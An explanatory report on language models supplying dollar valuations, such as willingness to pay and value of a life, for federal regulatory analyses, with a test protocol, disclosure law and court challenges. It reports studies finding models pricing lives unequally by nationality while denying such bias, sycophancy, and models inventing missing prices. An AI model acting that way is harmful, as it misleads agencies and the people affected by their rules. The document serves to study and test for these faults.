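In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred models' willingness to pay from their choices. They showed 240 pairs of hotel rooms to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Pro and told the models to choose a room from each pair for a user. If a harbour view raises the chance that a model picks a room as much as a HK$300 price cut does, the model's implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$300.

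When given no information about the user, Gemini valued access to the hotel's club at HK$849 a night, GPT-4o at HK$1,349 and Llama at HK$1,874. Guests in an earlier study were willing to pay HK$437. All three models valued the club more than the guests did but the view less, so dividing every model price by the same number would not correct them.

Listing the same two rooms in the opposite order raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and cut Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini's value barely changed. It also varied the least of the three when the researchers reworded the prompt or repeated it ten times with some randomness in the output. Several smaller models tended to pick the first room regardless of its features.

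Descriptions also had large effects. When the researchers deleted a phrase about the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of access fell by about half in all three models. People might react similarly, since these extras have some value. The response to the harbour view is harder to defend. When the researchers added a few lines about beautiful boats and sunsets, the view's value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. A model that reads a lobby group's lyrical account of a wetland could overvalue the wetland in the same way.

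Information about the user changed the prices most. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything, Gemini's value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. That is partly reasonable, because the price no longer mattered to the traveller. But when the researchers also showed Gemini three past choices of the more expensive room, its choices began to favour higher prices for their own sake. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. An analyst who mentions that a settlement fund will pay for a restoration project may get a similar jump in the model's valuation.

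Even a fixed prompt can produce contradictory values. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $250 for hotel A, which costs $200, and $330 for hotel B, which costs $260. Hotel B is then the better deal by $20, so its price would have to rise by $20 to make the two equally attractive. If the model is asked directly what price change would do this and gives a $10 cut, its estimates conflict.

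*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on six models with flights, apartments and hotels. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 13 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, six out of 48, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detectable conflicts, probably because its noisy answers made conflicts harder to detect, but it had the largest average error on hotels. The study didn't test people, who also contradict themselves.

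### Prices on lives and on time

The most alarming results come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a score, called a utility, to every outcome. For N lives in country X, the score follows the curve

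U = a × ln(N) + b

where a and b are numbers fitted separately for each country. Two groups of people are worth the same to the model when their scores are equal. Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. One Japanese life then scores 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln(10) is 2.3. This is roughly the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. An analysis that used it would count ten American deaths as one Japanese death.

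Critics question whether GPT-4o has any such valuations. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the country comparisons with a rating scale. GPT-4o chose the neutral midpoint for every pair of countries, and a ranking appeared only when they removed that option. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so this isn't an exact replication, but it shows that the ranking depends on forbidding ties. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same pattern across 24 models, with between 48 and 100 percent of answers about stated preferences being "equal" or "depends" when the format allowed them.

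Asking in both orders doesn't fully solve the problem of position bias. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines this problem and also compares models' answers in Korean and English. Each of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, reversed its preference between the two languages on two to six of the 18 value dilemmas.

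*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences a model shows when choosing between outcomes affect its other behavior. Rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94 percent of further choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay or translation won a competition. The outcome was one that ranked either high or low for that model. A panel of AI judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under plain instructions to try harder won 77 percent of the time, so the judges could detect better work.

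These critiques weaken the claim that models have fixed goals about whose lives matter. They are less reassuring for rulemaking, because a model can put a skewed number in a table without caring about the outcome, and no figure for the value of a life is neutral. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that a model may deny favouring any nationality when asked outright. An agency should therefore test the numbers that appear in drafts and give little weight to a model's statements about its values.

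Mazeika and colleagues also measured time preference, by offering a choice between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. On a typical curve of this kind, $1,000 is worth $909 today if it arrives in one year and $667 if it arrives in five. At a constant rate that matches the one-year value, the five-year value is $621. Many people discount hyperbolically, but agencies are supposed to use constant rates under Circular A-4. If the model chooses the rate, it may apply a different one to each delay without reporting it.

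### Whether simulated respondents can replace a survey

Market researchers have tried using models to imitate consumers, because a model can answer ten thousand survey questions in an afternoon. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, to estimate what people would pay for features of household products and computers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in one laptop study, the model's values for storage and memory were 64 to 90 percent of the human ones. For new features, the researchers had to train the model further on earlier human answers. MSI's summary of the work, *How Well Do LLMs Predict WTP?*, warns that this training may not help with unrelated products. An agency could perhaps train a model on trout surveys to predict what people would pay for a change to a trout programme, but it couldn't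 assume the same model would work for mussels.

The best evidence for simulation concerns longer lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of short biographies that differed in income, age at death and other details, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers ran the model before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have memorised them. GPT-5.4's values for longevity and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

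An error of up to 50 percent is impressive for a model, but it may be too large for an agency to rely on. If the right value for preventing a death is $10 million, the model's estimate could be anywhere from $5 million to $15 million. The ventilation rule breaks even at $8.1 million with a 3 percent discount rate, so it could pass or fail depending on where the estimate falls in that range.

Surveys about public policy have given weaker results. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint experiments, on topics such as climate agreements and housing, with five models, giving each simulated respondent the demographic profile of a real one. The models reproduced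 how often people chose options with each feature and often got the direction of a feature's effect right, but they were much less accurate about its size. The typical error was often above 5 percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in such experiments. No model predicted individual people's choices well enough to meet the researchers' standard, and switching models often changed the estimates by more than ordinary sampling error.

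*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a survey about home heating. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly predicted 77 percent of choices, which the paper describes as too low for practical use.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a study by Peng and colleagues in which simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of 164 questions. This matters for non-use values because a few households that would pay a great deal can account for much of the average. A simulation that misses those households could underestimate the total even if it is accurate for the typical household.

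A more promising use is to combine many simulated answers with a smaller human sample. Suppose a model predicts an average of $40 across 5,000 simulated households. The agency also surveys 300 real households, who offer an average of $30, while the model predicts $42 for them. Subtracting the $12 error from $40 gives a corrected estimate of $28. The correction works if the 300 are a random sample of the population that the simulation represents. It saves money only where the model predicts differences between people well. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) suggests that models may do this for a question about paying $4 more for a latte but not for one about banning gas stoves. They probably also predict these differences poorly for questions about distant whales.

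Simulated answers shouldn't replace a survey in an agency's main estimate. Willingness to pay reflects the choices of people with limited money, so simulations have to be checked against evidence from people. That evidence is scarcest for the goods agencies most want to simulate. If models consistently predict the results of new surveys before publication, an agency could reasonably use one to estimate values for goods that fall between well-studied ones, as a more flexible form of benefit transfer. For now, simulated respondents are useful for finding confusing questions before a real survey begins.

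### Which models researchers have tested

| Study | Models | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Kling | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5; GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra | Advising |
| Reusens and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Advising |
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B; Qwen 3.6 27B; Claude Opus 4.8; Llama 3.3 70B; Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judging what a described user would pay |
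| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models; GPT-4o for the exchange rates above | Choosing |
| Zhou and Ackerman | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.6 Plus | Choosing |
| Hung and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Imitating |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | GPT-5.4, plus six older or smaller OpenAI models | Imitating |

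None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Hung and colleagues avoided advanced models because of their cost. Newer models will probably be more coherent, as Sonnet 5 and Terra were. But coherence is little reason to expect their dollar values to be closer to people's, so an agency has to test the version it uses.

### A test protocol for an agency

The agency should begin with ten of its own finished analyses. Staff remove the prices and ask the model to complete the analyses from the parameter file. They then delete one price from the file and see whether the model flags the gap or invents a number. Since the published versions may be in the model's training data, staff should also change some of the facts, such as the number of deaths, and include a few analyses that the agency never released.

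Evaluators can test for bias with pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail. One pair might attribute the same rule to a Democratic or a Republican administration. Another might say that the analyst hopes the rule will pass or that it will fail, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Other pairs change only who benefits, such as old or young people, or residents of a rich or a poor county. None of the studies in the table used political pairs like these to test the prices models assign. Mazeika and colleagues did find that models' preferences on 150 American policy proposals cluster together, consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. This is a reason to test whether the prices lean the same way, though it doesn't show that they do.

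The remaining tests follow the research above. The criteria below are suggested starting points. The agency should set its own criteria before it sees any results, as Alexander and Kling did with their predictions for the second round.

| Test | What staff change | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied values | Nothing; the file is complete | Every value, unit and dollar year is correct in 60 of 60 runs |
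| Missing value | Delete one price from the file | The draft flags the gap and invents nothing in 60 of 60 runs |
| Paired prompts | Party, the analyst's hopes or the affected group | Official values are identical; averages of other values differ by less than 5 percent |
| Price | Raise the cost to each household | Support falls, and drops below half at a cost the household could plausibly bear |
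| Scope | Offer more of the same good | The larger amount is worth at least as much |
| Order and wording | Swap the options; rephrase the request | Values move by less than 10 percent and the rule's result stays the same |
| Closeness | Hide a well-supported human estimate | The model's value is inside that study's range of uncertainty |

Where guidance prescribes different values for two groups, the paired test should check for that difference instead. The price, scope and closeness tests matter only if the agency wants the model to suggest values. Hung and colleagues passed a model on direction if it got the direction right for more than 70 percent of features. That threshold may be enough for exploratory research, but an agency shouldn't accept a method that gets the direction wrong three times in ten.

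The figure of 60 runs is based on the chance of seeing an error at least once. If a model makes the error in 5 percent of its drafts, that chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n runs, or 40 percent for ten runs and 95 percent for 60. Sixty runs without the error are therefore fairly good evidence that its rate is below 5 percent, though only for analyses like those in the test.

A spread between runs can also reverse a decision. With a VSL of $11 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the wetland rule passes if each household values the wetland at more than about $5.45. Suppose ten runs of one prompt give these values:

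$4, $5, $5, $6, $6, $6, $6, $7, $7, $8

The rule appears to pass based on the average of $6, but it fails in three of the ten drafts, so an agency that ran the model once would have had a 30 percent chance of getting a failing draft. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about $1.15. Dividing it by the square root of ten gives a standard error of about $0.37 for the average.

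More runs of the same prompt make the average more precise, but they can't reveal whether the wording has shifted it. If a rephrased request gives ten values with the same spread and an average of $9, the $3 gap is about eight times the standard error of either average. Neither average is a safe estimate in that case, and the agency needs outside evidence. Smaller gaps take more runs to detect. With this much spread, staff would need about 115 runs of each prompt to measure the difference between two averages to within 5 percent.

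Staff should repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model or the agency changes its instructions or search tools. They also need to know which version they are testing. Alexander and Kling could reach the two newest models only under undated names, which may later refer to different models. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dated version of GPT-5.4. An agency can require dated versions in its contract. It can also keep some test cases private, even if it publishes the results, so that later models aren't trained on the answers.

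A model that fails the price or scope test can still draft text and code if it copies supplied values correctly. If it invents missing values, the agency shouldn't let it draft any part of the analysis that contains a valuation, however well it does on everything else.

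## Publishing what the model did and which values were used

An agency that has tested its model and chosen its values must still decide how much of this to publish. For half a century, federal courts have made agencies reveal the important data and computer models behind their rules. But neither Congress nor the White House clearly requires an agency to disclose that it used a language model to help write a particular impact analysis.

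### The duty to reveal data and explain models

The duty to disclose comes mainly from the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged EPA's limits on dust from new plants. EPA had relied partly on tests at existing plants, and the companies could not get the results and procedures in time to comment. The court sent the limits back, reasoning that an agency shouldn't base a rule on critical data that only it has seen.

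*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) applied the same thinking to computer models. EPA had used a model of the electricity industry to compare possible limits on pollution from coal plants. The court upheld the limits but said an agency using such a model must disclose its assumptions and data, consider comments on them and admit uncertainty. Responsibility for the policy must also stay with "the agency rather than the computer".

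*Owner-Operator Independent Drivers v. FMCSA* (2007) is the closest precedent for an impact analysis, because the disputed model was part of one. The truck-safety agency had let drivers drive 11 hours a day instead of 10. In its analysis, the agency weighed the savings against extra crashes by tired drivers, but it revealed an important part of its method for estimating those crashes only with the final rule. The court struck down the 11-hour limit because the public had no chance to comment on the method and the agency had not properly explained it. An agency that waits until its final rule to reveal how it valued a wetland takes a similar risk.

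A year later, in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the same court dealt with partial disclosure. The Federal Communications Commission had approved internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their signals. The commission published staff studies with passages blacked out. The court held that an agency can't rely on the helpful parts of a study and hide the rest. An agency that relied on a model's search for studies would have trouble under this decision if it published the studies the model found supporting $10 million but not the ones it found against that figure.

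### Where the duty stops

The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment, but it doesn't mention data or models. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to invent further procedures. Brett Kavanaugh, then on the appeals court, wrote in the radio case that the *Portland Cement* duty was inconsistent with both the act and *Vermont Yankee*. He now sits on the Supreme Court, so the duty may not survive unchanged. Disclosure for EPA's air rules is less at risk because the Clean Air Act itself requires the agency to publish the data and methods behind most of them.

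Agencies can also usually withhold drafts and internal advice written before a decision, so that staff can speak frankly. In *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this protection to draft opinions on endangered species. Facts get less protection than advice, but a chat with a language model mixes the two. A prompt such as "Give me the best case for $8 million" looks like deliberation and the table of studies the model returns looks like fact, but an agency could try to withhold both.

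The duty to explain also probably does not apply to every use of a language model. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency relying on a model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. Their argument concerns agencies that approve the model's work with little review, and they leave lighter uses for later. Cary Coglianese, in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, recalls contractors who photocopied public comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand. It seems odd to require an agency to explain in court a tool that does the same sorting.

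It would be sensible to require disclosure when the agency relies on a model's output as evidence. If a model copies a value of a statistical life from the Transportation Department's guidance, the guidance supports the figure and readers can check it there. If a model proposes $6 per household for a wetland and the analysis cites nothing else, the model is the agency's only evidence, and the truck case suggests that the agency must open the model to comment. An agency should also disclose that it used a tool to screen studies, since commenters would otherwise have no reason to look for studies the tool missed.

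*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that an agency using machine learning could probably satisfy a court with "second-order" data about how the model was designed, trained and tested. Such data may be enough for a model that predicts crashes, because testers can compare its predictions with later crashes. They are much less useful for a price, which testers can't check in this way. An agency could fully describe a model's training without helping readers understand the $6 price.

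### What the inventories contain

A December 2022 law requires agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports 3,611 uses in the 2025 government-wide inventory. Agencies classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact.

That label determines how much care an agency must take. In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for stopping a high-impact system that performs badly, and to stop using one whose risks they can't properly reduce. The Federation of American Scientists points out that agencies now have to build more of these safeguards themselves, which well-funded agencies can do more easily than small ones.

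Few tools used for impact analysis are likely to get the memorandum's high-impact label, which depends on whether a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. In its hiring guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) takes the view that AI output generally doesn't meet this test if an official independently reviews and adopts it. If other agencies read the memorandum the same way, the dollar value a model assigns to a human life could avoid the label if an official signed off on it. According to National Law Review, EPA's inventory lists only one high-impact use in operation, a tool that helps choose which hazardous-waste producers to inspect.

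Even a complete inventory would not show which rules a tool had been used for. Suppose an agency lists a drafting assistant available to 300 employees and issues 40 rules that year. The entry would be the same whether the assistant had written all 40 analyses or none. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has suggested that agencies "might prioritize transparency" to make their AI systems more legitimate or easier to review, but agencies don't have to follow the suggestion.

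### Asking the agency

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* (July 2025), Ascher proposed asking agencies about their use of AI in a public comment, which takes little effort. He argues that an agency may not have to disclose every use of AI, but it probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure.

His organisation, Governing for Impact, had tried this on a proposal to make it easier to dismiss federal employees in jobs that influence policy. It asked OPM 11 questions, covering whether and how OPM had used AI in the rulemaking, which product it had used, how it had selected and bought the product, and whether anyone had trained the product further for a special purpose, and on what data. Ascher's group also asked for the prompts and outputs, what staff did with the outputs and how they checked them, the data-security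 measures, and the role of anyone outside the agency.

OPM received 40,500 comments and issued the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), in February. Neither its summary of the comments nor its regulatory analysis discusses AI. OPM says it left several comments unanswered because they were out of scope, vague or incomplete, but it doesn't list them. Another commenter had complained that OPM refused to disclose its cost models. OPM replied that the rule imposed no costs on the general public. That is a weak answer, because people can have reason to check an agency's numbers even when the costs fall on someone else.

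Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have been slow. According to Skerry, Democracy Forward sued OMB, OPM and two other agencies in October 2025 over records about SweetREX, a tool for finding rules to repeal. The same month, the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Education Department, which it suspected of using AI on public comments. The first case was still open in May 2026, seven months later. A comment period usually lasts one or two months, so even a successful request would probably produce the records too late for anyone to comment on them.

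### When nobody can tell who wrote the text

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks the problem goes deeper than slow replies. In *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she points out that anyone who wants to challenge improper use of AI has to know which rules it helped to write. Agencies don't acknowledge using it in specific rulemakings, and readers can't reliably recognise AI text. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless a challenger has clear evidence that they didn't. The challenger therefore needs evidence before a court will look beyond the agency's account, but can't get that evidence without looking beyond it.

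Outsiders have never known exactly who writes a rule. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter examined agencies that pay contractors to write rules, and warned of conflicts of interest and weaker reasoning. Dooling argues that this uncertainty was tolerable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. She thinks AI removes the basis for that assumption.

The known examples support her point about the lack of information. In 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. The public learned of this through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, Government Executive reports. Other suspected cases have surfaced because documents contained false information, a clue that outsiders would not have if a competent draft used a badly chosen price.

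The gap matters less for someone who objects to the price itself. If the agency has published the $6 and its source, she can argue that $6 is wrong for this wetland without knowing who or what proposed it. But she needs to know about the model to argue that nobody at the agency made the choice, and an official's signature alone won't settle that argument. Dooling has written on Notice & Comment that AI systems can't make "values-laden policy decisions" and that having a "human in the loop" is a poor account of what agencies owe the public. To meet Dooling's concern, a disclosure has to include the official's own reason for the value.

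### Bills in Congress

In December 2025, Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act. It would require federal officials to label published content they created or altered with generative AI and to briefly explain the method. Agencies would have to publish yearly audits of their compliance, and employees who broke the rule could face discipline.

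The bill would probably not require a label on most impact analyses. It exempts any "routine textual draft or other text-based document" if an official used the tool for efficiency and agency staff reviewed the text before publication. Foster's office confirms in *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025) that the label would apply to AI images and videos and to AI text that no human had reviewed. The bill doesn't set a standard for the review, so an agency could publish a 300-page analysis without a label after a staff member skimmed it in an hour.

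In February, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the REAL Act as only introduced. Congress.wiki's *REAL Act* shows no progress since the day the bill was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Another bill, whose Senate text appears on Congress.wiki, would require agencies to release the scientific, technical and economic information behind a proposed rule. This would help more with valuations because it would apply whether or not a model supplied them. But the bill exempts anything agencies can withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, including trade secrets and internal deliberations.

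### A one-page disclosure

An agency can document its AI systems without waiting for Congress. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover the system's purpose and role, training data, measured performance, tests for failure, monitoring, available explanations, changes over time, the people responsible and the limits a vendor imposes. The dossier would be part of the official record of the decision, and its length would depend on how much was at stake.

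Most of that information is the same for every rule an agency analyzes with the same model, so the agency can write it once and link to it. Each impact analysis then needs only a page about its own use of the model. The invented example below shows this page for one value, the $6 each household would pay for the wetland in the earlier example. The value of a statistical life is $11 million.

| Item | Sample entry |
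|---|---|
| Result | Net benefits of +$6 million at a 3 percent discount rate and −$72 million at 7 percent. At 3 percent, the rule fails if the wetland is worth less than $5.45 per household. |
| Valuation table | $6 per household, paid once, 2025 dollars, ten million households. Average from a 2023 survey in the same region. Range of $3 to $9, which gives −$24 million to +$36 million at 3 percent. |
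| Model and version | General-purpose model, version of September 15, 2026, with web search on |
| Tasks | Searched for studies, wrote the code, drafted the description of the survey |
| Prompts that affected the value | "List published values for wetlands like this one and the population each study surveyed." Output in the log, entries 14 to 17. |
| Changes made by staff | The model's code counted $6 every year for ten years. An economist changed it to a single payment, which cut the benefit from $527 million to $60 million. |
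| Test results | Copied supplied values correctly in 60 of 60 runs and flagged a missing one in 60 of 60. Missed a known study in 9 of 20 searches, so staff repeated the search by hand. |
| Code and data | Public folder with the parameter file and a script that reproduces the result |
| Responsible official | Maria Lopez, chief economist, chose $6 on October 2, 2026, before seeing the net benefits, because the survey covered the same households and a loss of similar size. |

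The result comes first on the page because it is what most readers need. Caputo imagines an AI tool that shows members of Congress how an agency's conclusion depends on the value of a life, the discount rate and the baseline. An agency can write that explanation itself. An analysis may contain dozens of values, so the page should show only those that could reverse the decision and link to the full inventory.

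The agency should publish the page with the proposed rule, while people can still comment, and update it when it issues the final rule. If the vendor replaces the model in between, the page should list both versions and any value that changed. Caputo would require public notice whenever an update materially changes a system's results, and a shift from $6 to $9 in this analysis would be material.

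The line for staff changes is more important than it may look. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who disagreed with SweetREX had to justify themselves in writing, while its recommendations were presumed correct. An agency that handles prices this way will record few changes. A long analysis with no changes suggests either an unusually good draft or no real review, and the official should have to explain which.

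Every impact analysis should include the page, even if no model was used. Otherwise a missing page could mean either that staff didn't use AI or that they didn't report using it. A signed "none" gives a challenger a specific statement to disprove, which partly closes Dooling's information gap.

### Costs and ways around the form

More disclosure can make an analysis harder to understand. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, argue that judge-made doctrines have led agencies to write ever longer ones. Caputo's example is EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles, which took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. An agency that fears a lawsuit will be tempted to publish every exchange with its model. If an analysis took 60 prompts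 and each produced five pages, publishing them all would add 300 pages, and readers would have to search those pages for the one prompt that changed the wetland's price. Limiting the page to prompts that affected values avoids most of this problem.

The limit also protects useful conversations. An economist should be able to ask a model for the weakest point in her analysis without worrying that an opponent will quote the answer. She should have less protection when she asks for evidence supporting a particular price and then uses the answer in her analysis. Agencies can make this distinction themselves, because they can publish material that a court would let them withhold.

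Most of the page contains no trade secrets, though vendors may object that it does. A version date, a prompt and the agency's own test results reveal nothing about how the vendor built the model, and the agency can secure the right to publish them in its contract. For more sensitive details, Caputo suggests that courts let the challenger's experts see them under an order that keeps them from the public. He adds that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights. By the same reasoning, a model that secret shouldn't supply prices for a cost-benefit analysis.

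Gaming is harder to prevent. An employee can ask a chatbot on her own phone for a value and enter it in the spreadsheet as her own work. An official can choose the price after seeing the net benefits and backdate the decision. Staff can run a test ten times with different wording and report only the best result. Automatic logs on the agency's systems, dated entries in the parameter file, and occasional checks by GAO or by inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, would catch some of this. None of them would detect a chatbot used on a personal phone, though the value would still need a source that a reader could check.

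If opponents attack agencies whenever they disclose using a model, while courts presume that silent agencies did nothing wrong, officials will learn to keep quiet. This is the best argument for making the disclosure page compulsory. When every analysis has one, an agency that reports using a model for a literature search will not stand out.

### Whether to disclose the values or the tool

OPM's civil-service rule shows why a description of the tool is not enough. The agency estimates that the rule will save $13.2 million a year, mostly because it assumes each dismissal will take supervisors and personnel staff 600 fewer hours. OPM multiplies those hours by 112 dismissals and $182.04 an hour to get $12.2 million, but it cites no study for the 600-hour figure. If the true figure were 300 hours, the yearly savings would fall to about $7 million. OPM could have answered all 11 of Ascher's questions,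 and even shown that it used no AI, without justifying its assumption of 600 hours.

Because OPM published the assumption, a reader can find this weakness with a calculator. An agency that will publish only one thing should therefore publish the valuation table, with a source and a responsible person for each entry. Readers can also use the table to find bad values that people chose without help from a model.

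But the table won't show what a model left out, such as a relevant study or an effect of the regulation. The tool's name and version also matter if someone later finds a fault. Suppose a vendor discovers that one version of its model often failed to convert old dollars into current ones. If agencies have recorded the version, anyone can search for the analyses that used it and recheck their prices. Without that record, agencies would have to recheck every analysis from the period or hope that the error had done no harm.

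## Challenging a valuation in comments and in court

Once an agency publishes its valuations, outsiders can dispute them, first in comments on the proposed rule and later in court. A court examines whether the agency had evidence, considered objections and explained its choice, but seldom decides for itself what a wetland or a life is worth. A challenger therefore has to put her case to the agency before the comment period closes.

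### From the spreadsheet to the docket

Suppose an agency proposes the wetland rule with a VSL of $11 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a value of $6 per household for the wetland. Net benefits are $6 million. A factory owner thinks $6 per household is too high.

1. She obtains the analysis, spreadsheets and code. If the online docket lacks any of them, she writes at once to the official named in the proposal and asks for more time to comment. A refusal strengthens her case in court.
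2. She reproduces the total before changing anything: $246 million + $60 million − $300 million = +$6 million. If she gets a different answer, she may have found an error that matters more than the price.
3. She replaces only the disputed value. A newer survey of the same households found $4, which gives $246 million + $40 million − $300 million = −$14 million. If she changed the discount rate too, the agency could rebut that change and ignore the other.
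4. She shows whether the decision changes. Before rounding, the prevented deaths are worth $245.55 million, so the rule breaks even at about $5.45 per household. A value of $4 reverses the result, and $5.60 would not. She also tests the stricter and laxer alternatives, since a new price may leave the rule passing but make another version better.
5. She files all this during the comment period and attaches the survey and her spreadsheet. Judges normally look only at the rulemaking record, the documents and data the agency gathered for the rule.
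6. She preserves the point for court. The Clean Air Act bars objections that nobody raised "with reasonable specificity", and courts often apply a similar rule under other laws. If the disputed value first appears in the final rule, she may have to ask the agency to reconsider before a court will hear the objection. The deadline for suing can be as short as 60 days.

Opponents of a repeal follow the same steps, though they will more often be adding a missing benefit than correcting a price.

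The first lines of the comment should give the disputed number, the proposed replacement and the effect on the result. If an agency sorts comments with a model, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does, a comment that supports a rule but disputes one of its dollar values could be filed as support and the objection left unread. The agency would still be legally required to answer the objection if it was significant.

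### Requests for correction

OMB's guidelines under the Information Quality Act of 2000 require agencies to publish accurate and unbiased information and to let affected people ask for corrections. For influential numbers, agencies must disclose enough about their data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the result. A price from a single run of a language model, with no study behind it, would probably fail that standard.

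The requester identifies the figure, explains the error and proposes a correction. In 2019 OMB told agencies to reply within 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer. The requester can appeal, but only within the agency.

Courts have given the Act almost no force. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a trade group and the US Chamber of Commerce sought the data behind federal claims about salt and blood pressure. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that the Act gives no one a legal right to information or to its correctness. In 2015 the appeals court in Washington observed that almost every court to consider the question had agreed.

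While a rule is open for comment, agencies usually treat a correction request as another comment. The Act is more useful for correcting sources that many analyses copy, such as the EPA web page that gives the air office's old $5.5 million VSL in the wrong year's dollars. Fixing that page could prevent that error in many later drafts.

### Five disputes over costs and benefits

Courts usually judge agency rules under arbitrary-and-capricious review. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said a rule fails this test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

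*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) concerned a ban on most products containing asbestos. The law behind the ban required substantial evidence and the least burdensome adequate remedy, a stricter test than usual. The manufacturers challenged the cost of each life saved. For three of the products, the ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life. The appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban and came unusually close to ruling that a cost per life was simply too high. It faulted EPA for rejecting milder measures without proper study, ignoring the dangers of substitutes, and comparing discounted costs with undiscounted deaths. EPA had also stopped counting after 13 years and treated lives saved later as an unquantified benefit. The court accepted that such benefits can tip a close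 case but would not let them make up for a large gap between costs and quantified benefits.

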